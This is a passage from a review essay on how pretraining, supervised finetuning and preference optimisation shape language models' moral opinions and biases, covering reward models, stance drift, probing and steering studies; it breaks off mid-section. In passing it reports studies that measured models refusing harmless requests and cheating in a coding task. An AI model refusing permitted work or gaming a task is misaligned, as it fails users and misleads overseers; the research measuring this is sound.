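The ten reward models differed in developer, size and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed early on but stopped changing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

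More training data shrank the difference between Llama and Gemma. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. The choice of dataset mattered little. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap to the others remained at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a training method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

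These figures cover only agency and communion words in answers to a single question, so removing another bias could take more or fewer than 100,000 pairs. They do show that training different base models on the same preference data can produce different values. The base model can also influence an assistant in two ways, as the model that developers finetune and through the reward model that scores the assistant's answers.

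Christian and colleagues started their training runs from models that Meta and Google had already finetuned. Those runs alone would not show whether a bias came from pretraining or from the companies' finetuning, so the case for pretraining depends on the word probabilities in the base versions.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how models balance honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues asked models what someone would say to a friend whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. From the answers, they estimated how much weight a model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be either. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO, giving eight combinations. The choice of Qwen or Llama appeared to have more lasting influence than the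 dataset or the method, and the largest changes came in the first quarter of training. But this study also began with versions that Alibaba and Meta had already finetuned and did not test the base models, so some of the difference between Qwen and Llama may come from the companies' finetuning.

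## Which stage of finetuning sets a model's values

The experiments on reward models and on kindness started too late in training to show what SFT and preference optimisation each contribute. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from base models, ran both stages and tracked the models' opinions throughout. They concluded that SFT sets most of a model's opinions and that preference optimisation, as developers usually do it, rarely changes them.

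### Tracking opinions through training

Bhatia and colleagues used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen3. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and immigration. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

At every saved checkpoint, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these estimates over all its answers, given as three probabilities. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

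Two numbers describe how a stance changes during a stage of training:

drift magnitude = probability of the stance at the end − probability at the start

drift time = steps needed to get close to the stance's peak (or low point) / all steps in the stage.

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the peak or low point.

Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 after SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The drift time was 0.09, meaning the model was near its peak about 9% of the way through training. Three passes through WildChat take about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so the model reached this point at about the first checkpoint, or possibly sooner.

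The researchers also finetuned the same base model on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Neutral answers on immigration then rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The WildChat and Alpaca results both match the training data. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

As with the Knobe effect, the base model may not have been doing the task. "Neutral" included text that avoided taking a stance, so some of the early drift may come from the model learning to answer. But this can't explain the 0.37 gap between WildChat and Alpaca in the final probability of a neutral answer. Both runs started from the same base model, so the gap must come from the finetuning.

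It is less clear that "neutral" describes a value. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, so Llama may have picked up through SFT a habit that GPT-3.5 acquired in preference optimisation.

### Why preference optimisation changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimisation). SimPO is a variant of DPO that trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected answer, by a set margin. Unlike DPO, it doesn't compare the model with an earlier copy of itself.

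They describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent, which is a little too strong. In their UltraFeedback results for abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO changed no stance by more than 0.13, but PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did in Llama-3-3B.

Their explanation for the small changes is that the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone or style. The DPO objective shows why this matters. Training increases

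β × (gain in log-probability of the preferred answer − gain for the rejected answer),

where both gains are relative to the SFT model. Suppose both answers favour immigration, but one is better written. If the model becomes more supportive of immigration, the log-probability of both answers might rise by 3. The difference stays the same, so DPO does nothing to encourage the change. If the rejected answer opposes immigration, the same change might add 3 to the preferred answer and subtract 3 from the rejected one. The difference then grows by 6, and DPO favours the change.

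The researchers measured this "value gap" as the distance between the stance probabilities of the two answers. For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.70 for support, 0.25 for neutral and 0.05 for opposition is 0.07 away from one with 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. The largest possible distance, between a purely supportive and a purely opposing answer, is 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap.

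To test the explanation, they made a dataset with a large gap. Another model wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one run the supportive answers were the preferred ones, and in another the labels were reversed. These are the results on immigration for the Llama-3-3B model that had been through SFT on WildChat:

| Method | Change in support when trained to support | Change in opposition when trained to oppose |
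|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The DPO results fit the explanation well. On abortion, DPO raised opposition by 0.90 in one run and support by 0.84 in the other, reversing or replacing almost everything SFT had taught the model about the topic. DPO on UltraFeedback had changed no stance on immigration by more than 0.12, so the method can move opinions much further when its training data favor a particular stance.

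The differences between the three methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and SimPO's to its margin. But they trained DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the other two with 5 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, so DPO's steps were roughly twenty times larger, which alone might explain much of the differences in the table. The ranking also changes between runs. In another starting model, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54, while DPO raised them by 0.11 and 0.31.

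The comparison between stages has the same problem, because SFT used a learning rate forty times that of PPO and SimPO. These settings are ordinary, so the results are a fair guide to what developers usually get, but they don't show that imitating answers is inherently better at changing opinions than learning from preferences.

The study also excludes pretraining by design, so its claim that SFT is the dominant influence is relative only to preference optimisation. The cross-tuning experiments suggest that pretraining may still affect the outcome.

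A model's opinion on immigration also doesn't show a moral bias, because detecting one requires varying an irrelevant feature of the question. Still, the value gap suggests which stage biases might come from. Preference pairs probably rarely differ on whether someone caused a side effect intentionally, so SFT seems the more likely source of the Knobe effect. Preference optimisation could play a larger role in the habit of answering "no", since it would reinforce that habit directly if raters prefer cautious answers.

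### Gemini and Olmo

Similar evidence comes from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The comparison covers contrived dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating in a coding task and 50,000 real user prompts. The scores were very similar, so the later stages seem to have added little to these behaviours. The researchers credit pretraining and SFT together, because the comparison can't separate their effects, and warn against assuming that other model families work the same way.

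Knowing which stage sets a model's values may not tell developers which examples to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering out SFT examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly badly.

Results from Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developer released a checkpoint from every stage, give preference optimisation a larger role. *Where do LLM values come from* tested the checkpoints on 43,960 requests that each put two values in conflict, and ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favoured them. The ranking changed most during SFT on instructions and preference optimisation (DPO), less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check.

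SFT on instructions, including examples written for safety, made Olmo favour values such as age-appropriateness more strongly. DPO then reversed much of this, and the final model gave safety little priority. So a developer's ordinary preference data can undo what SFT taught, even if nobody deliberately constructs a large value gap.

Many of these values are tied to refusing requests, so a model that starts to comply more often will drop in dozens of rankings at once, even if only its tendency to refuse has changed. The researchers wrote a second set of requests that were less likely to prompt refusals, but changes in values were still somewhat related to refusal.

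One of their experiments also complicates the idea of a value gap. They trained the SFT version of Olmo with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was the safer one, and the model became less safe. The preferred answers were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. The effect of preference data may therefore depend on the model's own answers as well as the gap between the two answers in each pair.

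### Moral directions inside the network

These studies looked only at the models' answers. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, looks for each stage's effect in the activations. It covers 13 open models (7 to 72 billion parameters) and six moral systems, including deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (by the welfare they produce) and virtue ethics.

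The paper places the moral information that the models use in a "low-dimensional endorsement subspace", meaning that combinations of a few directions can describe it, even though an activation vector in a model of this size has thousands of components. Each moral system has its own direction in this subspace, but one direction can partly substitute for another when researchers intervene on the model. How well this works depends on which system they are targeting.

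The paper reports that the subspace is already recoverable in base models, and that SFT reshapes it while later preference learning does not. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues about the stages, and adds that SFT appears to modify a structure already present after pretraining. The comparison of stages probably uses fewer than 13 models, since it needs a checkpoint saved between SFT and preference optimisation.

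Finding the subspace in a base model also doesn't show that the model uses it to reach a verdict. Some of what researchers find this way may not represent anything moral. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes for five ethical frameworks in six models and found that the probes depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

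Preference optimisation could also change a model's judgements without changing the subspace. Suppose a story about a harmful side effect produces an activation of 2 along some direction after SFT and 5 after preference optimisation. The direction is the same, but later layers now receive a much stronger signal. A study of moral bias would need to compare both the directions and the activations along them at each stage.

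There may also be a less interesting reason why the directions can stand in for each other. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made one steering vector for Kantian deontology and one for utilitarianism in each of three finetuned models. They compared activations when the prompt asked for a decision under one of these theories with activations when it just asked for a decision and its reasons. The two vectors can be written as

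v(Kant) = s + d and v(utilitarian) = s − d,

where s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. Only 5–8% of each vector's squared length came from d. This means that the vectors were only about 30 degrees apart.

The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical framework without naming one. Steering with either vector moved the scores for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning together, and some answers were identical word for word. Prompting for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, so the models could tell the theories apart. If the directions in the endorsement study share a similar component, they might be interchangeable because they all make the model reason more about ethics, whatever it endorses.

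### Layer 8 of a small Llama

Chaudhury's patching experiment on Llama-3.2-1B appears to tell a different story. It led Chaudhury to conclude that preference training works through a few middle layers, with layer 8 of 16 standing out. The pairs of answers came from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the effect of each patch from the finetuned model into the base model was the change in

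m = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

As written, the formula sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so length can affect the result. Suppose the preferred answer has 120 tokens and the rejected one 80, and a patch raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 because finetuning has made chat-style text more probable. Then m rises by 40 × 0.1 = 4, even though the patch does not favour the content of the preferred answer. The measured effects were very large, around 160 for a patch at layer 9, so this is a real concern.

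The focus on layer 8 comes from a second analysis. Chaudhury measured the distance between the two models' activations at each layer and used LASSO regression to predict the effect of patching from these distances. LASSO sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero, and only layer 8 kept a nonzero one. But LASSO tends to keep just one of several correlated predictors, and distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated because the residual stream carries differences forward. The coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models at layer 8 went with a smaller gain from patching, which is odd if layer 8 carries the preference signal.

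Chaudhury also reduced the finetuned activations at layer 9 to their four main directions. The patch worked just as well: its average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. This could mean that preferences occupy only a few directions, as the endorsement study claims for moral judgements. But the four directions may mostly have captured the few very large components of the residual stream.

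Even if layer 8 matters as much as Chaudhury believes, this wouldn't contradict the endorsement study. Chaudhury's result is about where in the network the finished model differs from the base model, while the endorsement study is about when in training the difference arose. Both could be right if SFT changed a moral direction in the middle layers. They would conflict only if Chaudhury had isolated preference optimisation, but the experiment compared the base model with Meta's finished one, which had also been through SFT. Chaudhury's paper labels the finished model "DPO" in a figure but describes its training as supervised finetuning in the text.

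The middle layers may not matter most in other models either. *GRAFT* compared four models and placed the main effect of alignment training at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29–30, depending on the architecture. Whole-layer patches, like those used for the Knobe effect, also can't show which layer made a change. A better test of both claims would take a model like Olmo and patch its SFT checkpoint into the base model, then its DPO checkpoint into the SFT checkpoint, using the same moral stories each time.

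### AI judges and the strength of a reaction

*Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, ICML 2026) proposes a different split between the stages. Chun studied language models that developers use as judges to score other texts, and states that these models learn moral concepts in pretraining and, in preference finetuning, how strongly to respond. In people, by contrast, the two develop together.

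In the study, 40 models rated how harmful or supportive 3,032 social media comments were towards various groups. For each model and group, Chun calculated a vector of six numbers, each showing how much the model's ratings depended on one moral concern, such as fairness or purity, and compared it with a vector for human raters. The "orientation" score is (1 + cosine of the angle between the vectors) / 2, and the "calibration error" is the root-mean-square difference between their components.

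For example, if there are only two concerns and people's vector is (2, 0), a judge with the vector (1, 0) responds to the same concern as people but half as strongly. Its orientation is 1 and its error is 0.71. A judge with (0, 2) responds as strongly as people do but to the other concern, so its orientation is 0.5 and its error is 2. The calibration error therefore depends on direction as well as strength.

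Chun found that error fell steeply as orientation improved among human raters (a slope of −1.32) but only gently among models (−0.27). This difference is the evidence that error and orientation are more separable in models. But a gentle slope doesn't mean a weak relationship. Orientation accounted for 76% of the variation in error among models and only 56% among people, so by this measure the two were more closely linked in models. Short vectors, which represent weak reactions, would also produce a gentle slope because their direction has little effect on the error.

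Chun compared only finished models, not base versions or intermediate checkpoints, so the results don't show what changes at each training stage. Chun describes the design as observational and the separability as a hypothesis to test. The first half of the claim has some independent support, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that during pretraining, models learn to separate moral concepts much as people do. The second half has no comparable support, and SFT changed stances so quickly in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues that it is doubtful that response strength changes only during preference optimisation. Running Chun's test on Olmo's checkpoints would show whether the length of the vectors changes mainly during SFT or during DPO.

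## Moral concepts in base models, layer by layer

If pretraining already teaches a model to distinguish betrayal from kindness, finetuning may only need to connect that distinction to the model's answers. Researchers have generally found such distinctions inside base models. It is harder to show that a model separates two texts because they differ morally, and not just because they use different words.

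### A direction for right and wrong

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, claimed to have found a "moral direction" in BERT. They took 54 verbs, such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put each into ten questions ("Should I lie?", "Is it okay to lie?" and so on) and averaged the model's vectors for these sentences. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction ran from "kill" and "murder" at one end to "congratulate" and "smile" at the other. The moral score of any new phrase is its position along that direction,

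score = u · m,

where u is the phrase's vector and m is the moral direction. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

The scores depended partly on context, with "killing people" at −1.0 and "killing time" at 0.4. They correlated at 0.78 with yes/no answers from 29 students and at 0.79 with answers from 234 people online. One odd exception was "eating meat", which scored −0.6, the same as stealing, although about nine in ten of the online participants approved of it.

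The direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the verbs. When the researchers started from random verbs instead, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. So the direction stood out partly because they had chosen verbs that differ morally.

The paper's title attributes moral bias to pretraining, but its sentence vectors came from SBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on pairs of sentences. A team that included Schramowski tested how much this extra training matters in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022). Without it, the moral scores of an English model correlated at −0.13 with people's answers, and those of the multilingual XLM-R at −0.30. After the researchers trained both models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, both correlations were 0.86.

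That training used no moral labels, so it probably didn't teach the models right from wrong. Multilingual BERT (0.65 in English) and a Chinese BERT (0.70) also did fairly well without it. Principal component analysis finds only the largest source of variation, so a low correlation may just mean that something else varied more. Most likely, pretraining supplied the moral information and the extra training made it prominent.

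Hämmerl and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on individual words and misunderstood negation. The same problem affects most of the later work.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Later studies replace the single scale from wrong to right with several kinds of moral concern, taken from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed this theory in 2004. It holds that people's moral judgements draw on a few innate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care and betrayal for loyalty. The foundations are divided into an "individualizing" group that protects individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and a "binding" group that holds communities together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Critics have called the choice of foundations contrived, and a rival theory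 reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. Surveys in different cultures also don't always find the two groups. Researchers who study language models use the theory mainly because it comes with questionnaires and with stories that people have already sorted by foundation. A model could learn to separate stories about loyalty from stories about care even if the theory were wrong about human minds.

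### Concept vectors in seven matched pairs

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for five of the foundations in seven matched pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took a set of short scenarios that psychologists had written for the theory and used a language model to expand it to about 200 per foundation. About 200 more scenarios describe breaches of convention that aren't moral wrongs. For each foundation and layer, the researchers calculated a concept vector from the residual stream at the last token:

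v = mean over the foundation's scenarios − mean over the convention scenarios.

They scaled v to length 1 and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. A post's score is v · h, where h is the residual stream at the post's last token. If v captures something general about care, posts about care should score higher than non-moral posts. The researchers divided the distance between the two sets of scores by the spread within the sets. When both sets have the same shape, the result is the difference between their averages in standard deviations.

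In the base models, this separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 over all 35 combinations of model and foundation. The paper's description of the foundations as highly separable overstates this result. Even for authority, the most separable foundation, a random post about authority scored higher than a random non-moral post only 61% of the time in the median base model, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. These figures come from the best layer for each combination, so they are somewhat higher than a layer chosen in advance would give.

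Finetuning increased the separation by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. The researchers compared each finetuned model with its base model at the layer where the base model had done best. This favors the base model, because its best result probably includes some luck, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases.

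Finetuning also made the vectors more consistent in the Llama models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, when they should have scored higher. After finetuning, this happened at 4% of layers. The researchers conclude that moral structure comes from pretraining and that finetuning selectively changes it. This agrees with the study that found an endorsement subspace in base models.

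### No common moral layer

In the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, the raw distance between moral and non-moral posts stays fairly small until about layer 24, then rises sharply in the last four layers. Much of this rise occurs because the residual stream vectors get longer. The standardised measure corrects for this but still grows towards the end of the network in Qwen2.5-7B and the finetuned Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, the vectors often point the wrong way in the middle layers.

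The same study also used sparse autoencoders, and they give a different picture. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b,

where b is a constant and nearly all of the strengths f are zero. The directions are called features. The autoencoder for the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 of them and uses about 64 per token. Since each feature is active on only a small share of text, researchers can look up the passages that activate it most and often see what they have in common.

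For each foundation, the researchers picked the ten features whose directions were closest to that of the concept vector. In the Llama models, the match was closest in the middle of the network, at layer 19 in the base version and layer 15 in the finetuned one. In the finetuned Qwen2.5-7B, the match was close at layer 3, weak in the middle layers and closest at layer 23. In a larger Qwen model, it was closest at layer 39. These don't have to be the layers where posts separate best, because a concept can be easy to read from an activation even when it is spread over many features.

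The shift from layer 19 to layer 15 is weak evidence about finetuning. The researchers examined only every fourth layer, so the two peaks are neighbouring measurements. Different teams also trained the two autoencoders, using different text and different rules for selecting features. The same problem affects the paper's finding that loyalty and fairness matched features best in the base Llama, and care and sanctity in the finetuned one.

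The features show what the concept vectors contain. Care in the finetuned Llama splits into features for physical suffering and emotional distress, among others. Many other features look more like topics than moral judgements. The authority features, for example, include one for mentions of governments and national leaders and one for the founding of institutions. A post about a president would activate the first whether it defended the president's authority, attacked it or just reported a visit.

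Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for ethical theories rather than moral foundations, and they studied two assistants, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, instead of base models. The assistants reasoned about moral problems in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories, for example giving 40 to Kantian deontology and 30 to utilitarianism. The researchers trained probes to predict this division from the activation at the end of the step. The probes were most accurate at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen.

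However, the exact layers mean little. In Llama, 26 other layers were almost as good as layer 63, and in Qwen, 14 others were almost as good as layer 17. The Qwen probes failed to train properly at 23 layers, from layer 57 onwards, so nobody knows whether Qwen has a late peak like Llama's. Even the best probes reduced the error by only 17% to 22% compared with predicting the average division for each step.

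Huang and colleagues also estimated that steering would reduce switching between theories the most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. They did this by adding a vector to saved activations and applying the probe again, without running the rest of the model, so the estimate is weak evidence about where steering works. But it illustrates that the layer with the best probe isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

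### What steering did

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested steering by adding a foundation's concept vector to the residual stream at the last token while each model rated statements from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for that foundation changed almost in proportion to the strength of the vector. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with the ten best features had a larger effect than steering with the concept vector.

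The effect of finetuning again depended on the model family. The researchers expressed the vector's strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length and calculated how many points the rating moved per unit of strength. Finetuning raised this slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. The models kept their general abilities up to a strength of 0.2, which would move the rating by about 0.03 points in the base Mistral and 0.52 points in the finetuned one. The base Qwen models, however, were two to four times as responsive as the finetuned ones.

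The base Mistral's weak response could mean that its moral directions have little influence on its judgements. It could also mean that the model barely uses the rating scale, which is also a concern with the base models' ratings of the Knobe stories.

### Six probes in a small base model

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied how the foundations relate to each other inside a model, mainly using OLMo-2 1B, a base model with 16 layers. For each of six foundations, including liberty, it used 40 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A linear probe learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The probe's weights form a vector that gives the direction in which the two kinds of sentence differ.

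The cosine of the angle between two such directions measures how similar they are. It would be close to 1 for every pair if all six probes had found one general signal for moral content, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.26 (an angle of about 75 degrees), so the directions are mostly distinct but share a component.

Six control probes for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic had an average cosine of 0.013. All six reached 100% accuracy, so the low cosine isn't due to probes that failed to learn. But it does depend on how the probes are built. When Reblitz-Richardson trained all six with the same set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because each direction then included the difference from that shared set. Pairing each moral sentence with its own neutral sentence avoids this.

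The comparison still somewhat favors the moral probes. Tense, grammar and topic are largely unrelated, so one wouldn't expect their directions to overlap. The six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, and many of the sentences are probably also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the shared component is moral or just emotional. A better control would be six probes for upsetting events that involve no wrongdoing, such as illness, storms and bereavement.

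The directions showed no sign of the theory's two groups. At every layer, the theory's division ranked fourth or lower among the ten possible ones. However, the test could not have confirmed the groups, because with only ten possible divisions of the six foundations, the p-value could not fall below 0.10. The same limit applied to the six Llama-2 and Mistral models.

The other study's concept vectors for five foundations don't fit the theory's groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was separate from the other foundations, also in 12. The two studies' results differ on sanctity, however, because care and sanctity were the most consistent pair in OLMo.

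### Dilemmas

A dilemma sets two moral foundations against each other. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more of pain. Reblitz-Richardson used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and trained a probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from neutral sentences.

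The directions for a dilemma's two foundations, such as care and authority, define a plane. The share of the squared length of the dilemma's direction that lies in this plane measures how much of the direction comes from the two foundations. At the best layer for each dilemma, the share averaged 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes defined by foundations that weren't in the dilemma. The two foundations contributed about equally.

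About 88% of the direction is unrelated to either foundation. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this part represents the unresolved conflict between the two moral claims. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the dilemmas are little stories and anything that distinguishes them from neutral sentences can contribute to the direction. Reblitz-Richardson's own analysis indicates that differences in style cause much of the gap between the dilemmas and the simpler moral sentences. Equal contributions from the two foundations would also be expected if the text just mentioned both suffering and rules. A useful control would be stories where care and authority favour the same action, such as a nurse who relieves a patient's pain by following the rules.

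### When the structure forms

OLMo's developer released checkpoints for every 1,000 steps of early pretraining, which makes it possible to see when the moral directions appear.

| Pretraining step | Average cosine between moral directions | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | about 0.97 |

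Nearly all of the change happens in the first 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the model's pretraining. After that, the directions slowly move apart again.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure forms before probe accuracy levels off. This is true, but the lead is small. By step 2,000, the cosine had completed 89% of its rise and accuracy 78%, but at step 1,000 accuracy was slightly ahead, at 48% to the cosine's 43%. A safer conclusion is that both develop very early and at nearly the same time.

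Once a probe is right 97% of the time, its accuracy can't reveal much further change. A companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), therefore measures how much random noise must be added to the activations to make the probe fail. This amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, mostly because the size of the activations changed rather than because the representation became more fragile. After a correction for size, the two figures were 13.8 and 15.0, so this test also finds little change after the first few thousand steps.

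### Moral meaning or moral words

A probe can tell "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" by recognising the word "betrayed", without any information about whether the model treats betrayal as wrong. In the companion paper, a classifier based only on which words a sentence contains, with no language model, scored 86% on these pairs. The six foundation probes in OLMo were also 94% to 100% accurate after the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words into a meaning.

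The concept vectors came from short scenarios and still worked on Reddit posts, so they don't depend only on the scenarios' wording. But posts about authority presumably mention police, bosses and parents just as the scenarios do, so the vectors could still partly reflect shared vocabulary. The researchers also checked length and sentiment, and found no negative tone common to all the moral scenarios. But the individual foundations differed in tone. The authority scenarios were more negative than the convention scenarios and the loyalty scenarios were more positive, so tone could still contribute to each vector.

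Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper has the best control for vocabulary. It uses 200 pairs of sentences that describe the same action, with a milder word changing its moral quality. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother, or a man gives his last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the word changes the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles. The probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the changed words with the others.

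In the finished OLMo-2 1B, the probe was right on 84.8% of the new type of sentence, compared with 59.8% for the classifier that uses only words. This ability appeared between steps 2,000 and 9,000 of pretraining, a little later than the ability to detect single moral words. During early pretraining, probes on these sentences came to work best in layers 8 to 10 of 16. These results are good evidence that base models learn something more general than a list of moral words.

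It doesn't fully rule out a simpler explanation. The word classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated symbols, so what it learns about one can't help it with the other. A language model gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, so a probe that has learned that "humiliate" marks the bad sentence may also recognise "hurt" without taking the rest of the sentence into account. But the probe works best on the middle layers, which counts against this explanation because the similarity between words is already available in the first layers.

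A stricter test would use the same words in both the right and the wrong sentences. Suppose that a judge frees or jails a prisoner who is innocent or guilty. Freeing the innocent and jailing the guilty are just, and the other two combinations are unjust. If a probe only adds up a separate score for each word, then

score(free, innocent) + score(jail, guilty) = score(free, guilty) + score(jail, innocent),

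because both sides contain the same four words. The probe therefore can't score both just outcomes above both unjust ones. If it succeeds on such sentences, the model must have combined the verb with the description of the prisoner.

The same approach would work for the Knobe effect. Knobe's two stories about the chairman differ mainly in the words "harm" and "help", so a probe that separates them may be detecting only those words. Researchers could add stories in which the program harms a disease-carrying mosquito or helps a dictator. A probe trained on the original stories should classify the new ones by whether the outcome is morally good or bad, even when that conflicts with the usual sense of "harm" and "help". If a base model passed this test, researchers could then test whether the distinction affects its verdict, and whether finetuning changes that effect.

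## How finetuning connects moral framing to the verdict

A base model can represent a moral distinction without using it in its answers. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report such a case in *Decoded but Unused* (ICML 2026 workshop). They described the same events either sympathetically or critically and asked the base and finetuned versions of Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified. A probe could distinguish the two framings in both models, but only the finetuned model's verdict changed with the framing. The researchers conclude that finetuning changes how the model uses a representation it already had from pretraining.

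Prakash and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how models remember what is in which box, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also describes finetuning as rewiring moral structure that was already there. *Decoded but Unused* goes further by tracing the path from framing to verdict inside the finetuned model, but it has much less evidence about the base model.

### A hundred stories told three ways

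Half of the dilemmas come from the series *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. Each sympathetic, condemning or abstract version is 400 to 900 characters long. In one dilemma, the servant Hodor holds a door shut so that others can escape, and dies. The sympathetic version says he did not hesitate, while the condemning version says the family he served used a man who could not understand what they were asking, and then left him there.

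A story's score is again the gap between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No". The shift for a dilemma is the sympathetic story's score minus the condemning story's.

| Measure | Base model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| 95% interval for the average | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Best probe accuracy | 0.92 (layer 25) | 0.97 (layer 14) |
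| Alignment cosine at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by nearly 200,000, while a shift of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04. Some very large shifts raise the finetuned model's average, but even its median shift is 6.83.

### The angle between framing and verdict

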